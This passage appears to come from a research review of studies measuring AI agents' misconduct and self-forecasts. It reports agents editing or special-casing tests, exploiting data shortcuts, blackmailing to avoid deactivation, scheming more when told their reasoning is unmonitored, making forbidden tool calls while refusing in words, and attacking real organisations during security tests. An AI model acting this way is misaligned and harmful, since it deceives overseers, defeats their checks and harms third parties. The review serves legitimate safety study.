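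Hiding the test files, which agents could otherwise read and edit, cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks. Making the files read-only gave a result in between. It worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing tests. GPT-5 also cheated in ways that read-only files can't prevent, such as writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

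To forecast the effect of a lock, an agent would therefore have to know how it would cheat as well as how often. If it would normally edit the tests, it should expect the lock to greatly reduce its cheating. If it would instead write special code to pass them, its forecast of cheating should hardly change, even though its forecast of editing files should fall.

Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Allowing several attempts raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, perhaps because agents are more willing to cheat after honest attempts have failed.

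In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) made both the honest route and the shortcut harder. One of their tasks is Wordle, a game in which a player has a few attempts to guess a five-letter word. The agent can also look through a set of folders, one of which contains the answer. When the researchers reduced the number of guesses from six to as few as two, agents generally cheated more. Agents cheated less when the researchers hid the answer deeper in the folders or encrypted it.

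Two of the five models read the answer every time the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to look for it. An agent that forecast the same rate for both situations would have missed the largest possible change in its behaviour. But telling an agent where the answer is changes what it knows as well as how much effort it needs to find it. The standard prompt also didn't forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues accept that an agent might open one out of curiosity.

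Even without a deliberate barrier, some agents are better than others at finding shortcuts. *CheatBench* (2026) compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on the same tasks. The older models came across fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat, and they cheated less often after finding a clue to one. The same environment can therefore give one model an opportunity that another lacks, just as Gibson's ledge is a seat only for someone of the right height. A forecast based on an older model's record could miss opportunities that a newer model might find.

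### Shortcuts that agents don't need

Agents also cheat when they could do the task honestly. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to build programs that predict a number or a category from a table of data. In one task, the same devices or users appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can either learn a real pattern or look up each device's earlier results. The lookup gives a better public score but fails on new devices. The researchers compared the public score with the score on data the agents never saw, and had two language models judge whether each final program exploited the shortcut.

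The judges found that agents had done so in 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, in 76.1% of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, so its low rate isn't clear evidence of honesty. In the runs where it did record experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

Half of the runs included an explicit rule against invalid methods. The rule lowered the average rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop. An agent that relied on the rule when forecasting would probably have expected a much larger drop.

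The amount of data made more difference. Agents exploited the shortcut in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data, but in 47.9% of runs with 100,000 rows. Prasad and colleagues suggest that legitimate patterns are easier to find in larger datasets. If so, this is another case of agents taking a shortcut more often when the permitted method is harder. However, the rate didn't fall in the task with repeated devices, where looking up earlier results remained an easy way to score well.

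### Monitoring

An agent does not reliably misbehave less when it knows someone will check its work, even though its misconduct is more likely to be noticed.

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* describes an experiment in which an agent facing deactivation could blackmail the person responsible. The prompt gave the probability of an audit as 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. Across three models, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. Naming the people or other agents who would suffer from the blackmail had no consistent effect.

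Mentioning audits may have reduced misbehaviour in models like Claude Sonnet 4 partly by suggesting that the scenario was a test. When told outright that it was an evaluation, Sonnet 4 misbehaved about as rarely as when told that the probability of an audit was high, while Claude Opus 4's behaviour hardly changed.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, found a change in the other direction. Their 400 scenarios test for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want. In some runs, the prompt told agents that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning. Compared with runs without monitoring, the rate of scheming rose from 77% to 82% for o4-mini, from 71% to 76% for o1 and from 63% to 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each rise is small enough to be due to chance, but the rate rose for all three closed models. Telling agents that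 their reasoning was also monitored had little effect.

The wording may explain some of the difference. From a stated audit probability, an agent learns how likely it is to get caught. From a message saying that people can't see its reasoning, it also learns where it can plan in secret. Ruan and colleagues suggest that monitoring may draw attention to the conflict between the agent and the people watching it. An agent that always expected oversight to improve its behaviour would sometimes predict a change in the wrong direction.

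The rates in this study may be too high. A language model judged whether each agent had schemed, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones. They report an accuracy of 83%, a precision of 83% and no missed cases. These figures are compatible only if the judge labelled every run in the sample as scheming, including the 17% that people considered honest.

### Pressure, goals and names

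Ruan and colleagues also compared the effects of pressure and goals. Without either, agents schemed in 22% to 32% of scenarios. Pressure, such as a threat to end the agent's contract if it found no serious problems, added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal, such as making sure people keep using the agent, raised the rate to between 74% and 81%. The prompt states that goal, so a forecaster could predict the largest effect in the study from the instructions alone.

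Pressure had a much larger effect in PropensityBench, where an agent chooses between a safe tool and a forbidden one. Sehwag and colleagues applied six kinds of pressure, including shortages of time, money and other resources. All the models in their main comparison chose the forbidden tool significantly more often under high pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 79% of the time.

They also changed the names of the forbidden tools. For example, they renamed a tool for forcibly gaining higher access rights so that it seemed only to enable direct access to some logs. Its function and the warnings in its description stayed the same. With harmless names, o4-mini chose such tools in 59.3% of cases, up from 15.8%. Renaming a tool doesn't change what an agent can do, so a forecaster who knew exactly what the environment made possible, but not how names affect the model, would have predicted no change.

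### Why the studies disagree

Converting the published rates to odds ratios makes the effects easier to compare.

| Change | Models | Kind | Rate before and after | Change in odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Ten | Affordance | 1.9% to 17.6% | Up 11-fold | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Ten | Affordance | 8.1% to 0.5% | Down 18-fold | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues |
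| Option to flag the task for a person | GPT-5 | Affordance | 54% to 9% | Down 12-fold | Zhong and colleagues |
| 100 rows of data instead of 100,000 | Seven | Affordance | 47.9% to 70.7% | Up 2.6-fold | Prasad and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions, short coding problems | GPT-5 | Words | 92% to 1% | Down about 1,000-fold | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | GPT-5 | Words | 66% to 54% | Down 1.7-fold | Zhong and colleagues |
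| Rule against invalid methods | Seven | Words | 60.2% to 54.0% | Down 1.3-fold | Prasad and colleagues |
| Harmless name for a forbidden tool | o4-mini | Words | 15.8% to 59.3% | Up 7.8-fold | Sehwag and colleagues |

Whether an agent's instructions or its affordances have the larger effect depends on the setting, and so does which of them a forecaster should give more weight. Several affordances changed the odds by a factor of ten or more, so a forecast that ignored them would have been badly wrong. Stricter instructions had by far the largest effect in the table, but a similar change in wording had very little effect on the same model in a different set of tasks.

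Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "pressure" to mean different things, such as a sentence about high stakes or a long series of failures. The effect of pressure may also depend on whether the honest route works. In PropensityBench, the safe tool always returns errors, so every run resembles the blocked version of the budget task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested eight versions but raised the stakes to critical only when the official route worked. Ruan and colleagues also designed tasks that agents could complete honestly, and pressure had a fairly small effect on those tasks.

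One result, from Ozer and Nti, doesn't fit this explanation. Their coding tasks had no honest way to pass every test, yet a threat of shutdown had no measurable effect on cheating.

The studies also differ in how hard the researchers worked to produce misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in their first environments, so they changed the environments until some appeared. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid nudging the agents, which is probably one reason their baseline rate was only 1.9%. They describe similar results from a 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues, in which scheming was rare in realistic scenarios but rose sharply when the prompt encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative.

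Searching for misconduct can distort the measured size of an effect as well as the overall rate. Suppose researchers rewrite a scenario that includes a threat until an agent misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misconduct. The threat itself may have had no effect, because the researchers selected wording that happened to produce misconduct with the threat in place, and almost any change might have reduced it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying out their rewritten environments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

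Experiments without nudges have a different problem, because rare behaviour is hard to estimate precisely. Even with over 600,000 samples, GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in ten of the 11 environments. If a model's true rate rose tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, an ordinary experiment would record zero both times. An agent that forecast 0% in both conditions would then appear to be right.

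Finally, cheating varies between models and, within the same model, between kinds of shortcut. *CheatBench* reports that agents that rarely cheat in one category can cheat frequently in another. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 also vary across studies. It took no shortcuts in its 168 runs for Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, but exploited the planted patterns in 76.1% of its runs for Prasad and colleagues, and in 73.3% even when the instructions included the rule against invalid methods. It may treat taking another team's credits as clear misconduct but using a misleading pattern in data as acceptable. If it forecast its behaviour from a general commitment not to cheat, it would correctly predict that it would leave the credits alone but fail to predict that it would exploit the patterns.

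## Experiments comparing refusals in words with actions through tools

Models often state a commitment by refusing a request. For example, a model asked for a patient's records without authorisation may write that data-protection rules prevent it from helping. Several research groups have tested whether models with tools act consistently with such refusals. They send the model a request it should decline, then score its text and its tool calls separately. They also vary the instructions, the tools, or both.

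Scoring the tool calls takes little interpretation, because each call is a structured command with a name and settings. A program can check whether an agent requested patient records from a database, regardless of what the agent wrote.

### Refusing a request while carrying it out

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Mahajan and colleagues' *Mind the Gap*, on stated values, is a different study.) They tested each model in six simulated settings: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each setting had seven forbidden requests. Two were direct, and five used a jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's safety training, such as asking it to play a character without rules. The experiment produced 13,533 usable runs with forbidden requests.

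A run counts as a "GAP" case if the agent makes at least one forbidden tool call but its final message refuses the request and contains none of the personal data the researchers planted. In one pharmaceutical case, the model replied that it had to follow data-protection protocols, but in the same run it queried a clinical database and exported a regulatory document, using settings the rules forbade.

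Some runs added safety wording to the agent's instructions, telling it to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain why it couldn't comply if a request seemed to violate privacy rules.

| Model | Any forbidden call, neutral wording | Any forbidden call, safety wording | Refusal plus forbidden call, neutral wording | Refusal plus forbidden call, safety wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
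| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 7% | 4% |

The safety wording reduced forbidden calls by all six models, and cut GPT-5.2's odds of making one to about a sixth. With that wording, 219 runs (about 5%) were still GAP cases.

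A model can have a low GAP rate simply because it rarely refuses, so it helps to look only at runs with a refusal. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. It made forbidden calls in 84% of all runs with those instructions, so knowing that it had refused barely helped predict whether it would make one. Claude made a forbidden call in only 7% of the runs where it refused.

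This result is harder to interpret because the researchers scored the agent's final message, which comes after its tool calls. An agent might query some records, see that they are confidential and decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but argue that the query is already a violation. They also point out that 167 of the 219 agents made only one forbidden call, which they find hard to explain as exploration. But an agent that queried the records once and then decided to refuse would also make only one call.

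Claude had a low rate of forbidden calls mostly because it rarely used tools. With neutral wording, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models made a forbidden call 76% to 89% of the time.

One of Claude's runs shows how a belief about the environment can lead a model to act against its own commitment. Asked to play a character who ignores security policies, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four sets of login credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would stop anything improper. A prediction based only on its resolution would therefore have been wrong. The controls did block the calls in this run, but other versions of the environment had none.

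The researchers also compared runs in which software blocked forbidden calls with runs in which nothing did. Agents attempted forbidden calls about equally often in both. But they found out about the block only when it stopped them, and a single attempt counted against them, so the result doesn't show that agents ignore blocks.

### The same request with and without tools

In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found that agents built on several models wrote refusals that followed the policy while still proposing unsafe tool calls. Blocking the calls did not always stop the agents from proposing more.

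The same researchers measured the effect of tool access in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026). They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to make bank transfers. The policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. They ran each prompt without tools, with working tools, and with tools but forbidden transfers blocked, for 1,500 runs in all.

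Without tools, Llama never gave advice that violated the policy. With tools, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of runs with plain requests, and in 85% when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000 because of the limit, but with tools it sent $1,000 twice.

Presenting the transfer as an emergency had opposite effects on the two models, lowering Llama's rate from 63% to 12% and raising Mistral's from 0% to 18%. A forecaster who expected emergencies to make any agent break the rules more often would have been wrong about Llama.

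The experiment covers one task and two fairly old models, and Yu and colleagues designed the prompts as stress tests, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The contrast between text and action is also less clear than their summary suggests. They write that both models complied perfectly without tools, but in their results Mistral gave advice that broke the policy in up to 18% of cases. And a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so the fact that it made none isn't evidence of restraint.

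Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, dealt with the timing problem by collecting the refusal in a separate conversation. They gave five open models 384 harmful requests, once in ordinary chat and once with tools. Of the requests each model refused in chat, the share that led it to make unsafe calls when it had tools ranged from 10% (Command R 7B) to 52% (Qwen3-14B).

These refusals can't be reactions to what a tool returned. However, the versions with tools also named specific tools to use, while the chat versions mentioned none, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Safety instructions again helped unevenly, lowering the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

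Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in chat and is related to refusing. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all. The weaker pattern therefore explains at most part of the difference.

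### Judging an action and taking it

Besides refusing, a careful agent can ask the user before it acts. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models a proposed action in each of 48 scenarios and asked whether they would go ahead, ask permission, request missing information or refuse. The models then received the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools.

Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%. Still, each model took the proposed action more often in scenarios where it more often chose to go ahead when judging, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.75. In forecasting terms, the judgements had a large bias but fair discrimination.

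Some pairs of scenarios differed mainly in whether the action could be undone, such as moving a file to the bin versus deleting it permanently. Models chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. What a model says can therefore depend on what its environment makes possible, at least when a short description spells it out. However, some of these pairs also differed in other ways, and the published comparison doesn't show whether the models' actions changed by a similar amount.

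Pochampally cautions that several things changed between judging and acting. When acting, the models didn't see the proposed action, had to construct their own tool calls and weren't told anything about permission. Any of these differences could have made them ask less often.

### Knowing that a tool is needed

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied the harmless decision of whether to use a calculator or a search engine. This matters because a model has no reason to misreport its calculator use to make itself look good.

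The researchers gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools. If a model got any of its ten answers to a question wrong, the researchers counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model used it.

The models either failed to call a tool they needed or called one they didn't need in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest error rate, mainly because it failed to use a calculator it needed in 39% of all the arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B mostly made the opposite mistake, using the calculator unnecessarily in 38% of all the arithmetic problems. This error is mild because a calculator takes little effort to use.

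To find out where the decisions went wrong, Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model needed the tool for each question. They attributed a wrong decision to recognition if the classifier was wrong, and to the step from recognition to action if the classifier was right. Most errors were of the second kind in both models for which they report the breakdown.

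They trained another classifier to predict whether the model would call the tool. When the model begins its answer, the two classifiers relied on almost unrelated features of its activity. Forcing two of the models to follow the first classifier's reading reduced the mismatches by 35% to 77%.

It is less certain that the models knew they needed a tool. The researchers trained the classifier on the correct answers, so it may have learned to recognise long sums, which are hard for any small model. In that case, the model's activity contained the information, but the classifier, rather than the model, turned it into a judgement. Singh and colleagues' work with a simple classifier raised a similar doubt about introspection.

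Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model's judgement controls its action in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They altered the internal activity of three open models to push their verdict on a forbidden action towards "block". At the standard strength, this changed the models' preference for the action only 1% to 4% as much as altering the activity most closely tied to the action itself. They measured preference from the probabilities the models gave to a fixed list of actions, and did not let the models act. If the result holds for working agents, a forecast based on an agent's own safety judgement could be wrong even when that judgement is right.

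### Why a refusal is not a forecast

A model that writes "I can't help with that" is declining a request, not predicting how often it would call a tool if the same request came up in another run. If it then calls the tool, its words and actions are inconsistent, but it hasn't made a wrong prediction. In Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, the refusal came after the action, so it couldn't have been a prediction of that action.

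These experiments show that what models say can differ from what they do when they have tools, which supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about questionnaires. But none of them shows that the models would have predicted their behaviour wrongly. GPT-5.2, for example, was not asked for a forecast, and might have given an 80% chance of making a forbidden call.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models, which had no tools, to forecast whether they would refuse 300 requests, each in three wordings. The models also rated their confidence and how harmful each request was. Gondil then sent each request to the same model in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its response correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

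For most of these requests, however, it was easy to predict whether a model would refuse. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% for requests labelled borderline and 57% for those labelled likely harmful. If a model also refused every clearly harmful request and none that were safer than borderline, a rule that predicted refusal only for the two most harmful of the five levels would be right about 93% of the time, without any knowledge of the model.

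Accuracy was only 56% to 79% for requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others, partly because the behaviour was inconsistent. If a model refuses one of three wordings, the same prediction for all three can be right at most two-thirds of the time.

A similar question would turn each of the experiments with tools into a test of forecasting:

| Experiment | What the model stated | Question to add before the run |
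|---|---|---|
| Cartagena and Teixeira | A refusal, after any tool calls | With these instructions and tools, how likely are you to make a forbidden call? |
| Yu and colleagues | A refusal, without tools | If you had the transfer tool, how likely would you be to exceed the limit or split the payment? |
| Gupta and colleagues | A refusal, in a separate chat | If this request came with these tools, how likely would you be to make an unsafe call? |
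| Pochampally | A judgement about a proposed action | If you had to do this task yourself, how likely would you be to ask the user first? |
| Cheng and colleagues | None in the main experiment | How likely are you to use the calculator for this problem? |

Researchers should ask a separate copy of the model for the forecast, because asking can change what the model does. In an additional experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked their models whether a tool was necessary just before the models answered. Asking changed whether the models used the tool in 18% to 49% of cases. The replies were also poor guides to actual need. Llama 3.1 8B said that no tool was necessary for any of the 817 factual questions, although it needed the search engine for 28% of them.

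Researchers would also need more runs of each task to measure the rates. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each configuration three times, which is too few runs to distinguish a 10% chance of a forbidden call from a 40% chance.

Even then, comparing agents with and without a transfer tool would be a weak test of the hypothesis, because any model that understands the question should forecast a 0% chance of making a transfer without the tool. A more informative experiment would give every agent the tool, tell some of them beforehand that software will block forbidden transfers, and independently add or remove the safety wording. The hypothesis predicts that forecasts would change with the wording about as much as behaviour does, but would hardly change with the block, even though the block changes behaviour.

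## Experiments on forecasting success and working time

Researchers have also asked agents whether they will succeed at a task and how long it will take. These forecasts concern ability and working time, not willingness, but they can show whether an agent takes its tools and obstacles into account. An agent can also say a task is too hard for it without admitting to misconduct.

### Confidence before and after failure

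In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks in one attempt. The models then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before giving its forecast.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the two better. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, although several of them distinguished the two better than most Claude models did.

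In a second experiment, models earned $1 for each task they solved and lost $1 for each one they failed. Each model received nine offers in a row and could decline any of them. Its earlier attempts and their results stayed in the prompt. It could solve half of the tasks, so its forecasts should have averaged 50%.

Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1's forecasts barely changed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell somewhat. By the fifth offer, Sonnet accepted about half of the tasks, as a perfect forecaster would. Its profits rose because it took fewer risks, not because it got better at picking tasks it could solve.

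### Forecasts during a task

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software by running commands. Ten models estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Most of the forecasts didn't improve as the models read the code and saw error messages, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to.

Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, and only four models could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail significantly better at the end than after the first tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail, so new information moved their forecasts on the failed tasks in the wrong direction.

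*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) varied what the forecaster could inspect. Three models attempted 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro, and another copy of the same model forecast whether each repair would work. Before the work began, the forecaster could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw the agent's steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished repair. In a final version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the finished repair before forecasting.

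The table gives the average forecast, with discrimination in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
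| After looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work began than after seeing the finished repair, which should have helped the most. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster first put the chance of success at 45%, noting that the agent would need the exact name of an internal setting and could not look it up. After seeing a plausible repair, it raised the forecast to 82%, but the repair failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a repair that looks right distracts the forecaster from how hard the task is.

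Claude succeeded in 27% of runs, and its average forecast of success fell from 58% to 17% during the work. The forecasts would have been unbiased on average as they passed 27%, but they would have been little use for identifying failures. Between the first and last checks, they fell by 38 points in runs that failed and 46 points in runs that succeeded.

Looking for bugs lowered GPT's forecasts by about the same amount for good and bad repairs. Claude's fell by 8 points for good repairs and 16 for bad ones, though the difference between these drops could also be due to chance. If the difference is real, Claude already had useful evidence that it was not using, and changing the question was enough to make it use some of it.

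The two studies conflict on whether Claude models gain or lose confidence as they work. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

Agents can also be slow to recognise failure. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models at each step how much more of their budget they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In runs that ended in failure, the models usually still called the task feasible after using 60% of the budget. Models' success rates were only weakly correlated with how well they forecast (about 0.35).

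### Forecasts of running time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they would take on each of 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects. They then timed the agents in separate runs with no time limit. Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, and the other two ran in Codex.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
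|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 13 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share of forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error | 2.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Slope | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |

The slope measures how much the forecasts change when the running time changes, with both on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 means that when the running time is ten times longer, so is the forecast. All three slopes are close to 1, so the agents judged the relative length of the tasks fairly well on average, although Sol's forecasts were about three times too long overall. Similarly, the invented agent that forecast 1% and 9% was wrong about the level of its misconduct but nearly right about the effect of the lock.

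But an exam question and a research project differ in obvious ways. Earlier models did much worse when every task was to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for most programs, with slopes of only 0.24 and 0.19. Opus 4.8 seemed well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes.

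Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested whether more information helped Claude Opus 5 and Sol forecast how long they would spend on these programs. The agents made forecasts from the task description alone, then with the documentation added, and finally with a sandbox where they could use tools to investigate. The additions didn't consistently reduce the errors, and they lengthened Sol's forecasts, which were already too long. Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes, however complex the program was. The additions may have clarified the size of the job, but Sol's running time depended on when it tends to stop.

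Agents can use information about time when they have it. When Sol could see the record of a finished run, its estimates of how long the run had taken were typically off by 7%. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, its typical error was more than fivefold. Fable's and Astra's errors grew to about 2.6-fold.

The agents overestimated their running time, but Lin and colleagues found that models underestimated the computation and other resources they would need more often than they overestimated them, in all 20 combinations of model and task type. An agent can make both errors if it underestimates how fast it writes. Suppose a run takes 48,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. At 80 tokens per second, the run lasts 10 minutes. An agent that expects to need 36,000 tokens but thinks it writes 30 per second will forecast 20 minutes.

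### Changing the software and tools

An earlier report on the same research, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, comes closer to testing a change of environment. It compares models' forecasts in Codex and Claude Code. The forecasts hardly differed between the two, and Fable's were within 20% of each other, but GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex.

This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence. The report compares turns rather than minutes, and the two programs differ in many ways besides the tools they offer. Nobody told the agents how the software would affect their work, so they may have been unaware of the effect rather than giving it too little weight.

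Another result suggests that agents do consider what they can operate. Fable 5 and Sol generally forecast that a skilled professional would take three to four times as long as they would themselves. But on tasks that require controlling a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, they expected the professional to be faster.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, varied tool access directly. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, either web search or a tool for running code, and asked it to state its confidence with each answer. They then looked at questions it got wrong with and without the tool. On a set of factual questions, search raised its average confidence in these wrong answers from 88% to 90%. On a set of competition maths problems, the code tool lowered it from 97% to 92%.

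The model's confidence therefore responded to its tools, but the results don't show whether it changed by the right amount, because the accuracy figures cover all questions and the confidence figures cover only wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 16% to 34% with search and fell from 12% to 4% with the code tool. The model also stated its confidence after using the tool and receiving its output.

### Why forecasting success differs from forecasting rule-breaking

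An agent can accurately forecast whether it will succeed without forecasting how. Suppose a coding agent passes its tests in 90% of runs whether or not the test files are locked. With locked files, it passes by editing the tests in 4% of runs and without editing them in 86%. With writable files, those figures are 30% and 60%. A forecast of 90% success is correct in both cases but doesn't show how the lock affects cheating.

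Forecasting success may also require less self-knowledge. In the original comparison, 271 of Barkan and colleagues' 1,140 Python tasks were solved by every model and 193 by none. A forecaster could do well on those 464 tasks just by judging their difficulty. In the airline test, by contrast, nearly all the reliable variation in rule-breaking was specific to each model.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* reports growing evidence that models can judge whether they will answer correctly and can anticipate which answer they would give. The two abilities vary differently across models, so they are probably separate skills. Predicting a choice between a permitted route and a shortcut is more like anticipating an answer than judging whether it will be correct.

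An agent's forecasts of success may also be a poor guide to what it does next. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents recognised at least 97% of these results as useless, but most kept searching. At many points, the researchers also asked a separate copy of the agent how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued and if it answered immediately. When these forecasts favoured answering, Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 32 of 595 cases, even though neither choice broke a rule.

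In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with paid tasks, models acted on their forecasts, accepting offers when their confidence was above some level and declining otherwise. But the models wrote the forecast and the decision in the same reply, so the forecast could directly influence the decision. Zhang and colleagues kept the forecasts out of the acting agent's prompt, as developers usually would.

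Forecasting working time is a separate skill from following an instruction about it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work on each task. When they asked for 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long, but Fable worked only 1.9 times as long. A forecast based on the instruction would therefore have been nearly right for Astra but badly wrong for Fable. Yet when nobody set a time, Fable forecast its own working time slightly better than Astra did.

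An agent that misjudges its chance of success can also misjudge how often it will break rules, although a good forecast of success doesn't guarantee a good forecast of rule-breaking. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, agents usually tried the official route before taking a shortcut. Suppose an agent knows that it will cheat in half of the runs where its honest attempt fails. If it expects to succeed honestly in 70% of runs, as GPT-5.2-Codex did on average before starting work, it will forecast cheating in 15%. If its honest attempts actually succeed in only 35%, it will cheat in about 33%, more than twice its forecast, even though it knows how often it cheats after failing.

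## Incidents, and whether the model believed the situation was real

In some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations, again after honest attempts had failed. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. Investigators later replayed parts of these runs with different evidence to compare what the models wrote about their situation with what they did.

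### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three of the incidents. In September, its *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* examined those three in depth and added a fourth. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left a connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

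Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems after its own target shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

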